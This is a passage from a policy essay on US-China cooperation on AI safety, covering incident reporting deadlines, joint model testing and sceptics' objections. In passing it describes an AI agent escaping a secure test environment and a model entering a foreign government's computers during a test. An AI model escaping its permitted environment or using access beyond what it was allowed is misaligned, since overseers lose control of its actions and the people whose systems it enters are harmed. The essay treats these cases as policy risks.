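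Notification also depends on companies telling their own governments. California's 15-day reporting deadline is far too long for a warning meant to head off retaliation, and even New York's 72 hours may be. China may be better prepared, because its rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a serious one. Members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none was law. The US government could therefore promise China a prompt warning and fail to give one because no company had reported the incident to it.

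Like the warnings in Ding's model, an incident report can also speed up a race. If a developer reports that its agent escaped from a secure test environment, rivals may conclude that the developer is ahead. It would help to disclose only what rivals need to protect themselves, such as which network the agent entered and how to shut it out. Advance notice of training runs is more likely to speed up a race because it directly reveals progress.

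Joint testing has worked between allies. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Rivals could start with an open-weight model, which both can already download. Each side would run the same tests separately and compare results, so neither would have to reveal a secret model. The comparison would show whether their testing methods agree, but it would not show what either government was hiding.

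Shared evaluation methods would be the basis for that. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Tests of whether an agent stays within its permitted environment would be a good first subject, unlike tests for biological weapons, whose questions and correct answers could help someone make a weapon.

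### The sceptics' case

Distrust over the copying of models is the most immediate obstacle. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November. About two weeks before Xi's visit, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. American laboratories may therefore fear that anything they share about their models or safeguards will help the companies they accuse.

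This fear is reasonable for information about unreleased models, but joint testing would add little to the copying that has already happened. A test of 10,000 questions with 1,000-token answers would produce ten million tokens, less than 1 percent of the billions that the agencies say the Chinese companies have already extracted. The detailed reasoning behind the answers could still be valuable, but testers could agree not to record it.

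Many in China also distrust American motives. In July 2026 Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, and they predicted tighter controls on China, according to Asia Times (2026). American actions since then partly support these claims. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. After the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne.

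Holding the first AI talks within the trade negotiations adds to the risk. This arrangement gave the talks senior officials' attention and a schedule of meetings, but a tariff dispute could now interrupt them. Either side might also offer cooperation on AI safety in exchange for chips or market access. The Americans and the Soviets kept their hotline separate from such bargaining, and an AI incident channel should be just as easy to use when trade talks have collapsed.

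More worryingly, a government could use the channel to excuse an attack. It could send an AI agent into a rival's network, collect what it wanted, and then report the intrusion as an accident. The victim could not immediately tell whether this was true, but it could ask for the agent's identifying details and instructions for stopping it, then see whether the intrusion ended. A state that reported the same kind of accident several times would soon lose credibility. Governments can also make excuses without the channel, since they already deny responsibility for cyberattacks.

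Neither side has to slow down under the September arrangements, so Dodge and Hochberg's strongest objection to arms control, that it slows the leader and helps China catch up, hardly applies. Sceptics have a better argument when they say that talks can take the place of limits. Leaders can point to a dialogue as evidence that they are managing the danger while their laboratories train models without restriction. An incident channel is still worth having, because the Medicare breach shows how easily an American company's model can get into a foreign government's computers during a test. But it would not help a government that feared a rival's secret training run, since neither side has promised to report one.
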